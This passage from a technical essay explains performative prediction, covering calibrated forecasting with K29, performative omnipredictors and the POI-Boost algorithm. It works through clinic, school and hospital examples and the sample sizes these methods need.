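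Because the average forecast must also be right, K29 produces roughly the earlier mixture of 0.499 and 0.5, without knowing the response function. Vovk and colleagues show that its forecasts also converge to 0.5 against Dawid's adversary. Anyone who can read those forecasts only to a limited precision will then find nothing wrong with them, although each one is still off by about a half.

A kernel can also represent infinitely many tests. Vovk and colleagues use one that shrinks along a bell curve as two forecasts move apart, so past errors count only if their forecasts were close to the candidate. They ran K29 with this kernel on 1,000 simulated coin flips, and its forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which essentially forecasts the past frequency. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, then rose during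 the ones but lingered around 0.5. The outcomes in these tests did not depend on the forecasts. For outcomes that do, Perdomo offers proofs but no experiments.

Error is harder to limit on tests that change sharply with the forecast. Perdomo and Recht give a kernel that covers every test whose values stay between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the forecast. The total error on each such test after T cases is at most √(2T), which averages 0.0014 per case after a million cases. For a test that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back within 0.01 on either side of some forecast, their formulas limit the average error to about 0.016 with the same kernel and number of cases. The limit keeps growing as the test gets steeper, so the kernel gives no useful limit for a test that jumps suddenly at 0.5.

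### From many rules to one predictor

Before each person arrives, K29 uses the past record to determine a rule that turns any features into a forecast, so after n people it has produced n rules. A school may then want to stop learning and use one predictor for everyone who comes later.

Perdomo keeps all n deterministic rules and, for each new person, picks one at random and publishes its forecast, so the final predictor is randomised. With the constant kernel, a new student has about a 4/7 chance of a forecast of 1. Using only the last rule would be a poor choice, because with this kernel it either always forecasts 1 or always forecasts 0. If the school applied it to everyone, the average forecast would be 0.6 too high or 0.8 too low, respectively.

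The proof has to show that small test errors during learning imply small errors on new people. For a single test c, let zᵢ be the value of c(x, p) × (p − y) for the person in round i. Let mᵢ be the expected value of zᵢ given the earlier rounds, which determine the rule used in round i but not the person or the outcome. The final predictor uses each rule with probability 1/n, so its true error on the test is the average of the mᵢ. K29 limits the average of the zᵢ, so it remains to show that the two averages are close.

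Earlier outcomes shape later rules, which affect later outcomes, so the usual argument for independent cases doesn't apply. But given everything that has happened so far, mᵢ − zᵢ is zero on average, like the winnings from a fair bet. The running sum of such differences is called a martingale. No difference is larger than 2, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a martingale can drift, the sum exceeds √(8n × ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ. Perdomo divides the permitted failure probability among the tests so that the result holds for all of them at once.

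This step relies on outcome performativity because a forecast of 0.53 must have the same effect whether it was published during learning or by the final predictor.

### How much data it takes

Perdomo's theorem covers any online method, not just K29. Suppose the method keeps every test's total error below R(n) after n rounds, and every test has values between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final predictor's error on every test in the collection C is then at most

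R(n)/n + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n).

For K29 with a finite list of tests, R(n) is √(n × |C|), so the first term becomes √(|C|/n). With 100 tests, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the first term is 0.010 and the second is 0.011, so the error limit is about 0.021. With 10,000 rounds, the limit rises tenfold to about 0.21. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error may be much smaller.

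The guarantee is again weaker for small groups. With a limit of 0.021, the error could still average about 0.1 for a fifth of the population, and it could be any size for a group of 2%.

The limit also depends on the type of test. For linear functions of the features and the forecast, K29's part of the limit is √(2/n), or 0.0014 after a million rounds. Perdomo also covers tests that combine up to s of d yes-or-no features, for which that part is 10√(dˢ/n). With 50 features combined in pairs, it is 0.5 after a million rounds, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 million rounds.

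Vovk's variant of the algorithm, K29*, halves K29's part of the limit when outcomes are either 0 or 1. It pulls forecasts towards 0.5 by adding (1 − 2p)/2 times the kernel of the case with itself to S(p). This replaces the squared error (y − p)² in the earlier calculation with p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. In the example with 100 tests, the total limit falls from 0.021 to 0.016.

*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a larger improvement for long lists of tests. Its forecaster weights each test, raises the weights of tests with large accumulated errors, and hedges against the weighted mixture. The total error grows like √(T × ln|C|) instead of √(T × |C|). With 10,000 tests and a million rounds, K29's part of the limit is 0.1, while this forecaster's would be around 0.005.

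Their general result doesn't directly apply to forecasts that change outcomes, because it averages over a randomised forecast while holding the outcome fixed, whereas the school's staff react to the forecast actually drawn. But for a yes-or-no outcome and tests that are continuous in the forecast, K29's search can find a single number that hedges against the weighted mixture. The forecast then doesn't need to be drawn at random, so the better rate should hold at the school too.

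### What the guarantee assumes

Perdomo assumes nothing about the shape of the response function. It can jump at one threshold, as in the school and clinic examples, or at many. The only continuity K29 requires is that each test vary continuously with the forecast, so a test can still treat students who changed schools quite differently from everyone else. Outcomes must lie in a known range, such as 0 to 1, but they don't have to be yes-or-no events.

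During learning, the guarantee also holds under some failures of outcome performativity. It allows for an adversary who takes every earlier forecast into account, so the forecasts stay calibrated even if students compete for the same counsellors or gradually come to see help as a stigma. The final predictor, however, is guaranteed to be calibrated only if new people come from the same population and respond as people did during learning.

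The hardest requirement to meet is that the forecaster must publish forecasts while still learning. Old records can't be used because their outcomes followed other forecasts, and K29 needs the outcome that follows the forecast it has just made. Real students therefore receive the early forecasts, including the 1 and 0 at the start of the table above, and whether they get help depends on those forecasts.

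K29 also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast. A video site learns within seconds whether a visitor clicked, so a million rounds are feasible. A school may wait four years to learn whether a student graduated, and in the meantime it has to publish forecasts for thousands of others. Farina and Perdomo extend their method to delayed outcomes, but many students still receive forecasts before the forecaster can correct its first mistakes.

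## The second view: a good model says what each decision would cause

At the clinic, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 both come true. Patients would prefer 0.7, but a forecaster who cares only about squared error would publish 0.1, because its performative risk is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the other forecast.

Kim and Perdomo start from this conflict between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones. They hold the second view, that the forecaster should supply a response model rather than look for the right forecast to publish, and that users should work out the best decision for themselves. For the clinic, the response model is a pair of numbers, 0.7 with care and 0.1 without.

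### Why one number is not enough

A survival forecast of 0.7 is correct both at a clinic where everyone gets care and care raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.7, and at a clinic where the chance is 0.7 with or without care. Staff who see only the forecast can't tell whether care improves survival.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe the same ambiguity in words. "This patient is at high risk" can mean that the patient will do badly unless a doctor intervenes, or will do badly regardless. An ordinary statistical forecast instead estimates what will happen if staff carry on as usual, so it blends the outcomes with and without treatment according to how often staff treated similar people in the past.

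Their medical example comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. Patients with a history of asthma had a lower predicted risk of dying because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors used the forecast to decide whom to admit, they would send these patients home, and many more of them would die than forecast. A forecaster who wanted the published number to come true would have to give asthmatics a middling risk, hoping that it would lead to middling treatment and middling results. A response model would instead show the doctor a low risk with intensive care and a high risk without it. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that lenders could predict the risk of default at each interest rate.

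Users who know that a forecast blends two outcomes may still separate them wrongly. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a perfectly calibrated forecast for one person is 2, of which the person's features explain 1. The decision-maker correctly infers that the remaining 1 reflects past treatment. Treatment therefore helps if past doses averaged +1 and harms if they averaged −1 (doses in this toy model can be negative). A decision-maker who assumes the wrong average switches to the worse action, and better calibration wouldn't prevent this.

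The problem is harder when users want different things. Zezulka and Genin imagine an employment office, based on an Austrian case, with too few training places. "Hawks" want to reserve the places for workers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training is wasted on those at highest risk. "Doves" want to give the places to the workers at highest risk. A forecast of each worker's risk doesn't show either side whom training would help. The forecaster could tune the forecasts to steer caseworkers towards one goal, for instance by labelling more women as moderate risks in an office full of hawks. The forecaster would then be settling the dispute without telling anyone, and Zezulka and Genin expect caseworkers to grow suspicious and change how they react to the forecasts.

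In an earlier analysis of Swiss administrative data, the same two researchers estimated workers' prospects with and without training. Training tended to help high-risk workers more, so they projected that the doves' policy would narrow the gap between men's and women's re-employment without raising long-term unemployment overall. That weakens the hawks' objection to the policy. The projections come from records rather than a trial, so they depend on the records containing everything that influenced both who got training and who found work. Other offices can't count on the same pattern, since trials elsewhere suggest that the benefit of help often doesn't rise steadily with risk.

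### Reading a decision off the model

Suppose we know the response function r(x, d) and have chosen a loss ℓ(d, y), where d is the decision and y the outcome. The expected loss of decision d for a person with features x is

r(x, d) × ℓ(d, 1) + (1 − r(x, d)) × ℓ(d, 0).

A decision's expected loss is the chance of the good outcome times the loss if it happens, plus the chance of the bad outcome times the loss if that happens. The optimal decision rule gives each person the decision with the smallest expected loss.

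No other rule has a lower performative risk. Under outcome performativity, a decision about one person doesn't change who is in the population or what happens to anyone else, so minimizing each person's expected loss also minimizes the average.

If the clinic's staff assign a loss of 1 to a death and a loss of c to giving care, the expected loss is 0.3 + c with care and 0.9 without it. They should give care when c is below 0.6, the amount by which care raises the chance of survival.

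| Loss | Expected loss with care | Expected loss without care | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0.3 | 0.9 | care |
| Deaths, plus 0.2 for care | 0.5 | 0.9 | care |
| Deaths, plus 0.65 for care | 0.95 | 0.9 | no care |
| Survivals | 0.7 | 0.1 | no care |

The last row is for someone who wants patients to die. The two probabilities are the same in every row, so the model works equally well for every goal, including this harmful one, without retraining.

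Users who only want accurate forecasts can use a response model too. Their possible decisions are the forecasts themselves, say 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Suppose the model predicts a survival probability of 0.1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.7 for the others. Minimizing squared error then means choosing a forecast of 0.1, while minimizing the steering loss 1 − y means choosing any forecast of 0.5 or more. The two goals still conflict, but users can now see from the model that the more accurate forecast would lead to 60 extra deaths per 100 patients.

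### One model for many losses

In practice nobody has r, only a learned model m. For any loss, a user can find the rule f that would be optimal if m were the response function. This rule depends on the loss, and it may be a bad one if m contains errors.

Kim and Perdomo call m a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a chosen collection and every rival rule h in a chosen class,

R(f) ≤ R(h) + ε.

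Here R is the performative risk and ε is a small tolerance. The decision rule derived from the model has a risk at most ε higher than that of the best competing rule, whichever of the losses a user picks.

The rivals might be "give care to everyone", "give care to nobody" and every rule that gives care to people above a certain age. The guarantee can be weak with such a short list, because all the rivals may be poor. If the class contains every possible rule, f has to be nearly as good as the optimal rule. In either case, the guarantee compares rules by the outcomes each would cause, as performative optimality requires.

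The term "omniprediction" comes from research on predictions that don't affect outcomes. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) explains that the aim there is also one predictor whose outputs users can adapt to losses unknown during training.

### Two ways the model has to be right

Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that users can switch losses after training if the model is good everywhere. Kim and Perdomo require less of the model. Let M(h) be the average loss rule h would have if outcomes came from the model m instead of the real world. Their two conditions limit the gap between M(h) and the real average loss R(h) for particular rules.

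The condition on rivals, performative outcome indistinguishability, requires M(h) and R(h) to differ by at most ε for every loss in the collection and every rival h. The model must therefore be approximately right, on average, about how well each rival would do if staff followed it.

Performative decision indistinguishability requires that, for every loss in the collection, M(f) and R(f) differ by at most ε, where f is the rule derived from the model for that loss.

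Neither condition requires m(x, d) to be right for any particular patient, since errors for different patients can cancel out.

If both conditions hold, m is a performative omnipredictor with an error of at most 2ε. The proof fixes a loss and a rival h, then proceeds in three steps.

1. R(f) ≤ M(f) + ε, by the condition on the model's own rules.
2. M(f) ≤ M(h), because f gives every person the decision with the lowest expected loss according to m, so no rule can look better than f in the model.
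3. M(h) ≤ R(h) + ε, by the condition on rivals.

Combining the three gives R(f) ≤ R(h) + 2ε. If ε is 0.02 and the loss counts deaths, following the model leads to at most 4 more deaths per 100 patients than following the best rival.

Step 1 fails only if the model overestimates how well its own rule would perform, and step 3 fails only if it underestimates how well a rival rule would perform. A model that underestimates its own rule or overestimates the rivals can still lead to good decisions.

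### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

Suppose the clinic's model gives every patient a survival probability of 0.05 with care and 0.1 without it, and the loss counts deaths. The rule that minimizes the predicted loss is to refuse care to everyone. Under that rule 10% of patients do survive, exactly as the model predicts, so the model meets the condition on its own rules. But if the clinic gave care to everyone, 70% would survive, not the 5% the model predicts.

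As an example of the opposite failure, suppose a hospital can offer an operation that helps young patients and harms old ones. Half the patients are young, and the model mixes up the two groups.

| | Actual survival with operation | Actual survival without | Model, with operation | Model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Old | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Suppose the only rival rules are to operate on everyone, which gives 60% average survival, and to operate on nobody, which gives 40%. The model gets both averages right, so the condition on rivals holds. The rule read off the model is to operate only on the old. The model predicts that 70% of patients will survive under this rule, but only 30% do, half as many as if surgeons operated on everyone. The model's errors for old and young patients cancel out when everyone gets the same treatment, as under both rivals,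 but add up under the model's rule, which treats the two groups differently.

The hospital would discover its mistake soon after adopting the rule, because 30% is far from 70%. The clinic would not discover its own, because its staff never try giving care. Checking the condition on rivals requires data in which staff sometimes make decisions that go against the model's recommendations. Kim and Perdomo learn their models from randomised trials, which supply such data.

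### What a user can and cannot get from the model

The two conditions are sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary. Suppose a model of the clinic predicts a 0.9 chance of survival with care and 0.3 without it. It overstates survival by 0.2 in both cases, so if the loss counts deaths, it fails both conditions for any tolerance below 0.2. But the difference between its two predictions is 0.6, the same as the true difference, so it leads to the right decision at every cost of care, and for the poisoner as well.

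This matters to people who want to argue about policies and not just follow one. Zezulka and Genin read performative omnipredictors as estimates of potential outcomes, the causal inference term for what would happen to a person under each available decision. They value these estimates because hawks and doves could use them both to find the best policy for each side's goal and to predict how well any proposed policy would do by either side's standards. Omniprediction as defined above guarantees good decisions but not accurate estimates of their results. With the model of 0.9 and 0.3, everyone would choose correctly, but 20 more patients in every 100 would die than they expected.

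To predict the results of policies, a model must meet the indistinguishability conditions, and perhaps others. The proof requires the model to be right about each of its own rules only under the loss that produced that rule. A dove who wants to know how the hawks' favourite rule would do by dovish standards therefore needs a further check, which the forecaster can provide by adding that rule to the set of rival rules.

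"Every loss in the collection" also covers only losses of the form ℓ(d, y), which depend on the decision made and the outcome that followed. Doctors may also consider what would have happened under the other decision. Suppose staff count a death as 1, and add 10 if the patient would have survived without care. If survival rates are 0.7 with care and 0.1 without, the share of patients who die with care but would have survived without it could be anywhere from zero to a tenth. The expected loss with care could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3, compared with 0.9 without care, so even a perfect response model doesn't show which decision has the lower expected loss.

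*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) works out when data are enough to decide such cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, they are enough if treatment never turns a good outcome into a bad one. The clinic would then know that care kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, and would give it. With three or more decisions, though, some losses of this kind cannot be replaced by any loss of the form ℓ(d, y), even when data are enough to decide.

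Releasing a response model could itself change how people respond. Zezulka and Genin assume that it doesn't. The assumption would fail, they say, if doctors who read that a patient will do well in hospital became complacent and gave worse treatment, or if a patient overheard the prediction and responded less well out of alarm. They think it is usually realistic to assume that the people who decide on treatment aren't the ones who provide it, and that staff either keep the predictions to themselves or pass them on with care. The first of these conditions may not hold in schools, where a counsellor may both choose which students to help and do the helping. If a counsellor relaxes after reading that a student has a 0.8 chance with help, the true chance with help is no longer 0.8.

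### A different mix of people

Suppose one clinic trains a model on its own patients, half of whom are old, and a second clinic, where 80% of patients are old, wants to use it. For some rule, the model's survival probabilities are 0.1 too high for the old and 0.1 too low for the young. These errors cancel out on average at the first clinic. At the second, the average prediction is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 too high.

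The forecaster can prepare for this at the first clinic by counting each old patient 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each young patient 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. Averages with these weights at the first clinic equal ordinary averages at the second, so the forecaster can detect the error of 0.06 in advance. Kim and Perdomo therefore require both indistinguishability conditions to hold under every weighting in a chosen collection. The three-step proof then works, with the same 2ε, for every population whose mix corresponds to one of the weightings. The second clinic needs no new outcome data or retraining. It can also keep the same rule, because f picks the best decision for each patient separately and so doesn't depend on the mix.

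They call this universal adaptability, after an earlier result for predictions that have no effect on outcomes. It covers changes in which patients turn up, but not changes in how patients respond to care. If nurses at the second clinic are less experienced and survival with care is 0.5 there, no weighting of the first clinic's patients will reveal it. Weighting also can't help with a type of patient the first clinic never saw.

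The change in the mix of patients also has to come from something other than the decision rule. Suppose strong patients survive with probability 0.9 with care and 0.8 without it, and frail patients with probability 0.5 and 0.3. The model's four probabilities are all correct, so the rule based on them is to give everyone care. But frail patients hear about the care and come to the clinic, until they make up 80% of its patients. If the clinic refused care to everyone, frail patients would go elsewhere and make up only 20%.

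With care for all, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 42% of the clinic's patients die. With care for none, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 30% die. The rival rule's death rate is 12 percentage points lower than the model's, even though the model contains no errors and every patient is better off with care. The proof fails at step 2, where it compares the two rules patient by patient. That comparison is valid only if both rules are applied to the same patients, and here each rule attracts different ones. It is also doubtful that the clinic should want the lower figure, since the frail patients who stay away may die elsewhere.

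### Is this a bandit problem under another name?

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees some features, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both, without finding out what any other action would have earned. Outcome performativity seems to fit this description, with the decision as the action and a low loss as the reward. The "direct method", a standard way of solving bandit problems, has the same two stages. As *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) describes it, the method first learns to predict each action's reward and then takes the action with the highest prediction.

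Kim and Perdomo reply that their forecaster gets richer feedback than a bandit learner, and they cite *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022). In that paper, the learner sees samples of the resulting data after each deployment of a model, not just a score. Jagadeesan and colleagues use these samples to bound how badly untried models could do, so their guarantee depends on how complex the shifts in the data are, regardless of how complex the reward is.

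Suppose the clinic gives a patient care, which adds 0.2 to the loss, and the patient survives. A bandit learner would observe only the loss of 0.2. Kim and Perdomo's forecaster observes that the patient survived, so it can calculate what the loss would have been under any other goal.

This reply is right about losses but doesn't help with decisions. The forecaster still never learns whether that patient would have survived without care, which is what makes bandit problems hard. Bandit learners could often record outcomes alongside rewards, and then they too could recalculate the reward for a new goal. For a clinic with one settled goal, learning a response model and acting on it is very close to the direct method.

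The difference is larger when the goal isn't settled. A model trained to predict one reward may be useless for another, while an omnipredictor has a guarantee for every loss in the collection. The theorem also shows how accurate the model has to be for this guarantee to hold: it must be right on average about the rival rules and its own. A bandit learner typically keeps making decisions as it learns, so it has to weigh what an experiment might teach against the burden on the person affected. Kim and Perdomo's forecaster instead learns from a completed trial, whose participants have already borne that burden.

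## How a performative omnipredictor is learned, and what it costs

Fitting a standard statistical model to data from a completed trial and using it to choose the best decisions can fail completely, as Kim and Perdomo show with a small example.

Each person has one feature x, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and receives a decision d, which is also +1 or −1. The chance of a good outcome is

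r(x, d) = 1/2 + β × x × d.

If β is 0.3, the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 when the decision matches the feature and 0.2 when it doesn't. The feature might be which of two subjects a student struggles with, and the decision might be which subject gets all the tutoring time. Matching each student's tutoring to the subject they struggle with produces 80% good outcomes, compared with 50% when every student is tutored in the same subject.

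Suppose a trial assigns the decisions by coin flip, and the forecaster fits a logistic regression to the results. This method multiplies x and d by a weight each, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Among people with x = +1, half get the matching decision, so (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 50% do well. The rate is also 50% among people with x = −1 and for each value of d. Neither x nor d predicts the outcome by itself, so the best-fitting weights are zero and the model returns 1/2 for every person under either decision. The model therefore can't show which decision is better for anyone, even with data from a larger trial.

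Adding the product of x and d as a third input would solve the problem here. But with 50 features there are 50 such products, plus 1,225 that combine the decision with a pair of features. The forecaster doesn't know beforehand which of them matter. The problem arises because logistic regression finds the best fit only among models of one form, and that fit can still be badly wrong about what a particular decision rule would achieve.

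### Correcting the model one rule at a time

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm, POI-Boost, corrects those errors directly. POI stands for performative outcome indistinguishability, which requires the model to be right on average about what each rule would achieve. The algorithm takes a collection of losses, a class of rival rules and a tolerance ε, and proceeds as follows.

1. Start with a model that gives every person a probability of 1/2 under every decision.
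2. Look for a loss and a rule on which the model's average loss and the real one differ by more than ε. The rule can be any rival, or the rule that the current model itself yields for that loss.
3. If there is such a pair, shift the model's probabilities for the decisions that this rule makes, then return to step 2. If there is none, stop.

If the algorithm stops, the model meets both conditions from the three-step proof, so it is a performative omnipredictor with an error of at most 2ε.

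In the example, let the loss be 1 − y, ε be 0.05, and the rivals be the four possible rules: match the feature, do the opposite, always +1, and always −1. Each correction shifts a probability by 0.05, as the proof below explains. If the algorithm always picks the rule with the largest gap, it starts like this.

| Correction | Rule | Good outcomes, reality | Good outcomes, model | New probability if matched | New probability if not |
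|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | 80% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | opposite | 20% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | match | 80% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | opposite | 20% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

After ten corrections the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. No gap is then larger than 0.05, so the algorithm stops.

The first correction makes the model's best decision the right one for everybody. The other nine are needed because a model still fails the test if it predicts 55% good outcomes under its own rule when the actual rate is 80%.

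The result depends heavily on which rivals are in the class. If the class contained only "always +1" and "always −1", which both produce 50% good outcomes, the algorithm would stop immediately and return the same useless 1/2 as logistic regression. That answer would still satisfy the definition, because neither rival does better.

### Why the corrections come to an end

Write Δ(d) for ℓ(d, 1) − ℓ(d, 0), the amount by which a good outcome changes the loss of decision d. The expected loss of d for a person with features x is ℓ(d, 0) + r(x, d) × Δ(d) in reality and ℓ(d, 0) + m(x, d) × Δ(d) in the model. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over people gives the gap for a rule h:

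g = R(h) − M(h) = E[Δ(h(x)) × (r(x, h(x)) − m(x, h(x)))].

The proof follows the squared distance between the model and the truth,

D = E[Σ (r(x, d) − m(x, d))²],

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. Suppose the algorithm has found a rule with a gap larger than ε in either direction. For each person it changes only the probability attached to h(x), the decision that this rule would make, by adding

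η × s × Δ(h(x)),

where s is +1 if g is positive and −1 if g is negative, and η is a step size still to be chosen. Expanding the square shows that D falls by

2η × |g| − η² × E[Δ(h(x))²].

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, |Δ| is at most 1, so D falls by more than 2ηε − η². This bound is greatest when η = ε, where it equals ε². The step is therefore ε × s × Δ(h(x)). The step printed in Kim and Perdomo's description of the algorithm has a different sign and scale, which don't fit their proof.

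In the example, matching leads to a lower loss than the model predicts, so s is −1. A good outcome lowers the loss by 1, so Δ is also −1. Their product is positive, so the correction raises the probability by 0.05, as it should. If a correction pushes a probability above 1 or below 0, the algorithm sets it to 1 or 0, which can only bring it closer to the true probability.

D can't fall below zero, and each decision adds at most 1 to it. With k decisions, there are at most k/ε² corrections, or 800 for two decisions and ε = 0.05. A model that starts at 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, which cuts the limit to 200. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, rivals or losses. In the example, D starts at 0.18, which limits the corrections to 72, but ten are enough because most reduce D by much more than the guaranteed minimum.

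The corrections don't have to start from predictions of 1/2, so a hospital could use them to repair a model it already has. For example, the model that mixed up young and old patients had the rule of operating only on the old, and it predicted that 70% of patients would survive under this rule when 30% did. Five corrections lower its survival probability for the old with the operation from 0.9 to 0.65, and for the young without it from 0.5 to 0.25. The model now gives the young a higher survival probability with the operation, 0.3, so its rule becomes to operate on everyone. Four more corrections bring its predictions for the two rival rules, operating on everyone and operating on nobody, within 0.05 of the truth.

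Survival under the model's rule has doubled to 60%, matching the better rival rule. But the model still predicts a 75% chance of survival for old patients who have the operation, when only 30% of them survive it. Operating only on young patients would raise overall survival to 70%, but the algorithm doesn't find this rule because nobody included it in the list of rivals.

*Multi-CATE* (2024) applies a related boosting method to estimates of treatment effects, using a small randomised trial to correct them.

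### One trial in place of a million

Step 2 requires the real average loss of every rival rule. Testing each rule on the public would take a separate experiment, but a single trial with randomly assigned decisions can replace them all.

To estimate a rule's loss from the trial, the forecaster uses only the people whose random decision is the one the rule would have made. With two equally likely decisions, that is about half of the participants, so each counts double. Suppose 1,000 people take part in the plus-or-minus-one trial. About 500 get a matching decision, and 100 of those do badly, so the estimated loss of the matching rule is 2 × 100/1,000 = 0.2. Of the other 500, 400 do badly, so the estimated loss of the opposite rule is 0.8. The forecaster can also estimate the loss of "always +1" from the 500 or so people who got +1, whether or not it matched.

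This method is called inverse propensity weighting. It weights each person by one divided by their propensity, which is the probability of receiving the decision they got. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) traces propensity scores to a 1983 paper by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin. The estimates are right on average because chance alone decides who drops out of the calculation. If doctors had chosen whom to treat, the people who remained could be healthier or sicker than those who dropped out.

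The estimates also have to be right for all the rules at once. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers can stray from its expected value, shows that

n = 2k² × ln(2N/δ)/ε²

cases are enough to estimate N average losses to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any of them is further off. With a million rules and 100 losses, N is 100 million. For two decisions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the answer is about 71,000 cases. The formula allows for losses as low as −1, and about 18,000 cases are enough if none is negative.

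Going from a million rules to a billion would raise the number of cases needed only from 71,000 to about 93,000. Adding possible decisions raises it far more, because fewer people in the trial get the decision that a given rule would have made. With ten decisions the formula gives about 1.8 million cases, although a sharper inequality would make the number grow roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, k, instead of its square.

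The full algorithm needs more data than this, for two reasons. First, with estimates that may be off by 0.05, the forecaster can't distinguish a real gap of 0.05 from no gap, and would have to ignore estimated gaps below 0.1 or collect more cases. Second, and more important, the formula covers only rules written down before anyone looks at the results. The model's own rules change with each correction, and the corrections depend on chance results in that trial, so a rule may look good in the data because it was fitted to that data.

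The simplest remedy is to use new cases in every round. Each round needs on the order of 1/ε² cases, and there may be on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so the total grows like 1/ε⁴, the rate Kim and Perdomo prove for the full algorithm. Halving the tolerance therefore requires 16 times as much data. In the worst case, 200 rounds of 71,000 cases would total about 14 million, more people than any school district or hospital could enroll in a trial.

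### Finding the rule with the largest gap

A class such as "treat everyone whose weighted sum of features is above some threshold" contains infinitely many rules, so the forecaster can't check them one at a time. Kim and Perdomo turn the search into a familiar problem called cost-sensitive classification. In this problem, each possible decision for each person has a numerical penalty, and the task is to find the rule in the class with the lowest total penalty.

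To set the costs for one loss, the forecaster gives the decision that a person actually received in the trial a cost of

k × (y − m(x, d)) × Δ(d)

and every other decision a cost of 0. In the first round of the example, where the loss is 1 − y and the model's probability is 1/2, a person who did well adds a cost of −1 to the decision they got, and a person who did badly adds a cost of +1. A rule gets a low total by making the decisions after which people did better than the model expected. The average cost of the matching rule comes to −0.3, which is exactly its gap. Running the search again with all the signs reversed finds gaps in the other direction.

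Bandit researchers use the same technique. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) describes how learning algorithms turn inverse propensity estimates into lists of costs and pass them to a cost-sensitive classifier. Any existing software for cost-sensitive classification can therefore perform the search in POI-Boost.

Even after the reduction, finding the best linear rule for arbitrary data is computationally hard in the worst case, so practical software returns a good rule that may not be the best. If the software misses a rule with a large gap, POI-Boost stops too early and the guarantee fails for that rule.

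### Keeping the model small

A finished model is a list of up to 200 corrections, and storing it carelessly would make it unusable. Some corrections depend on the model's decision rule at the time they were made. To apply the 150th correction to a new student, the school may need to know which decision the rule would have given after the first 149, which in turn depends on earlier corrections. If the software calls the earlier model twice at every stage, once for its probabilities and once for its decision, the work doubles with each correction and reaches about 2²⁰⁰ steps after 200 corrections.

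Kim and Perdomo avoid this by reusing what the software has already calculated. For each new person, the software keeps a short table with one probability per decision, each starting at 1/2, and goes through the corrections in order. If a correction concerns a rival, the software looks up the rival's decision and adjusts the probability for that decision. If it concerns the model's own rule for some loss, the software reads the preferred decision off the current table. Each correction takes one small step, so the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of corrections.

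### What the price buys

The algorithm has to search separately for every loss. With 100 losses and two searches per loss in each of 200 rounds, the classifier may have to run 40,000 times. For a list this short, the forecaster could instead use the trial to estimate every rule's loss and pick the rule with the lowest estimate for each of the 100 losses. The estimates are accurate to within 0.05, so each choice would be at most 0.1 worse than the best rival, which is the guarantee an omnipredictor gives with ε = 0.05. This takes only 100 runs of the classifier, 71,000 cases and no response model.

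A response model needs other benefits to justify the extra resources it takes to learn. It predicts what each rival would achieve, and it gives people who disagree about goals a common set of probabilities to argue from. It is much more attractive if one model can serve a set of losses too large to list, but that requires different conditions from the ones POI-Boost checks.

The amount of data needed may also fall. When forecasts have no effect on outcomes, an early omniprediction method also needed a lot of data, with the requirement growing like 1/ε¹⁰. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reduced this to about 1/ε² for a very wide range of losses, which is essentially the amount needed to minimise a single loss. Its predictor is randomised, so two identical people may get different forecasts. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*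 (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieved the same rate without randomising.

Earlier methods needed more data partly because they imposed stricter conditions than omniprediction requires. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) argues that the usual approach, making a predictor both calibrated and accurate on average under a set of tests, is strictly harder than omniprediction and needs more data. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) likewise finds that there are more omnipredictors than predictors that pass the indistinguishability tests, so methods designed to pass the tests may do unnecessary work. POI-Boost is also designed to pass tests of this kind. The clinic model that overstated survival by 0.2 failed both tests, yet every decision it led to was right. The 1/ε⁴ rate is probably more than the problem requires, though all these results concern forecasts that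 don't affect outcomes.

The restriction to yes-or-no outcomes looks less fundamental. Farina and Perdomo give efficient methods for omniprediction with several possible outcomes, again for forecasts that don't affect the outcome. A model for such outcomes needs a probability for each outcome under each decision, whereas POI-Boost needs only one number per decision.

Learning is harder when there are many possible decisions. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* notes that learning from logged decisions through cost-weighted classification works when there are few. A choice between care and no care has few enough options, and so does a forecast rounded to the nearest tenth. A drug dose that can take any value would first have to be rounded to a few levels, and each extra level means a longer trial and more corrections.

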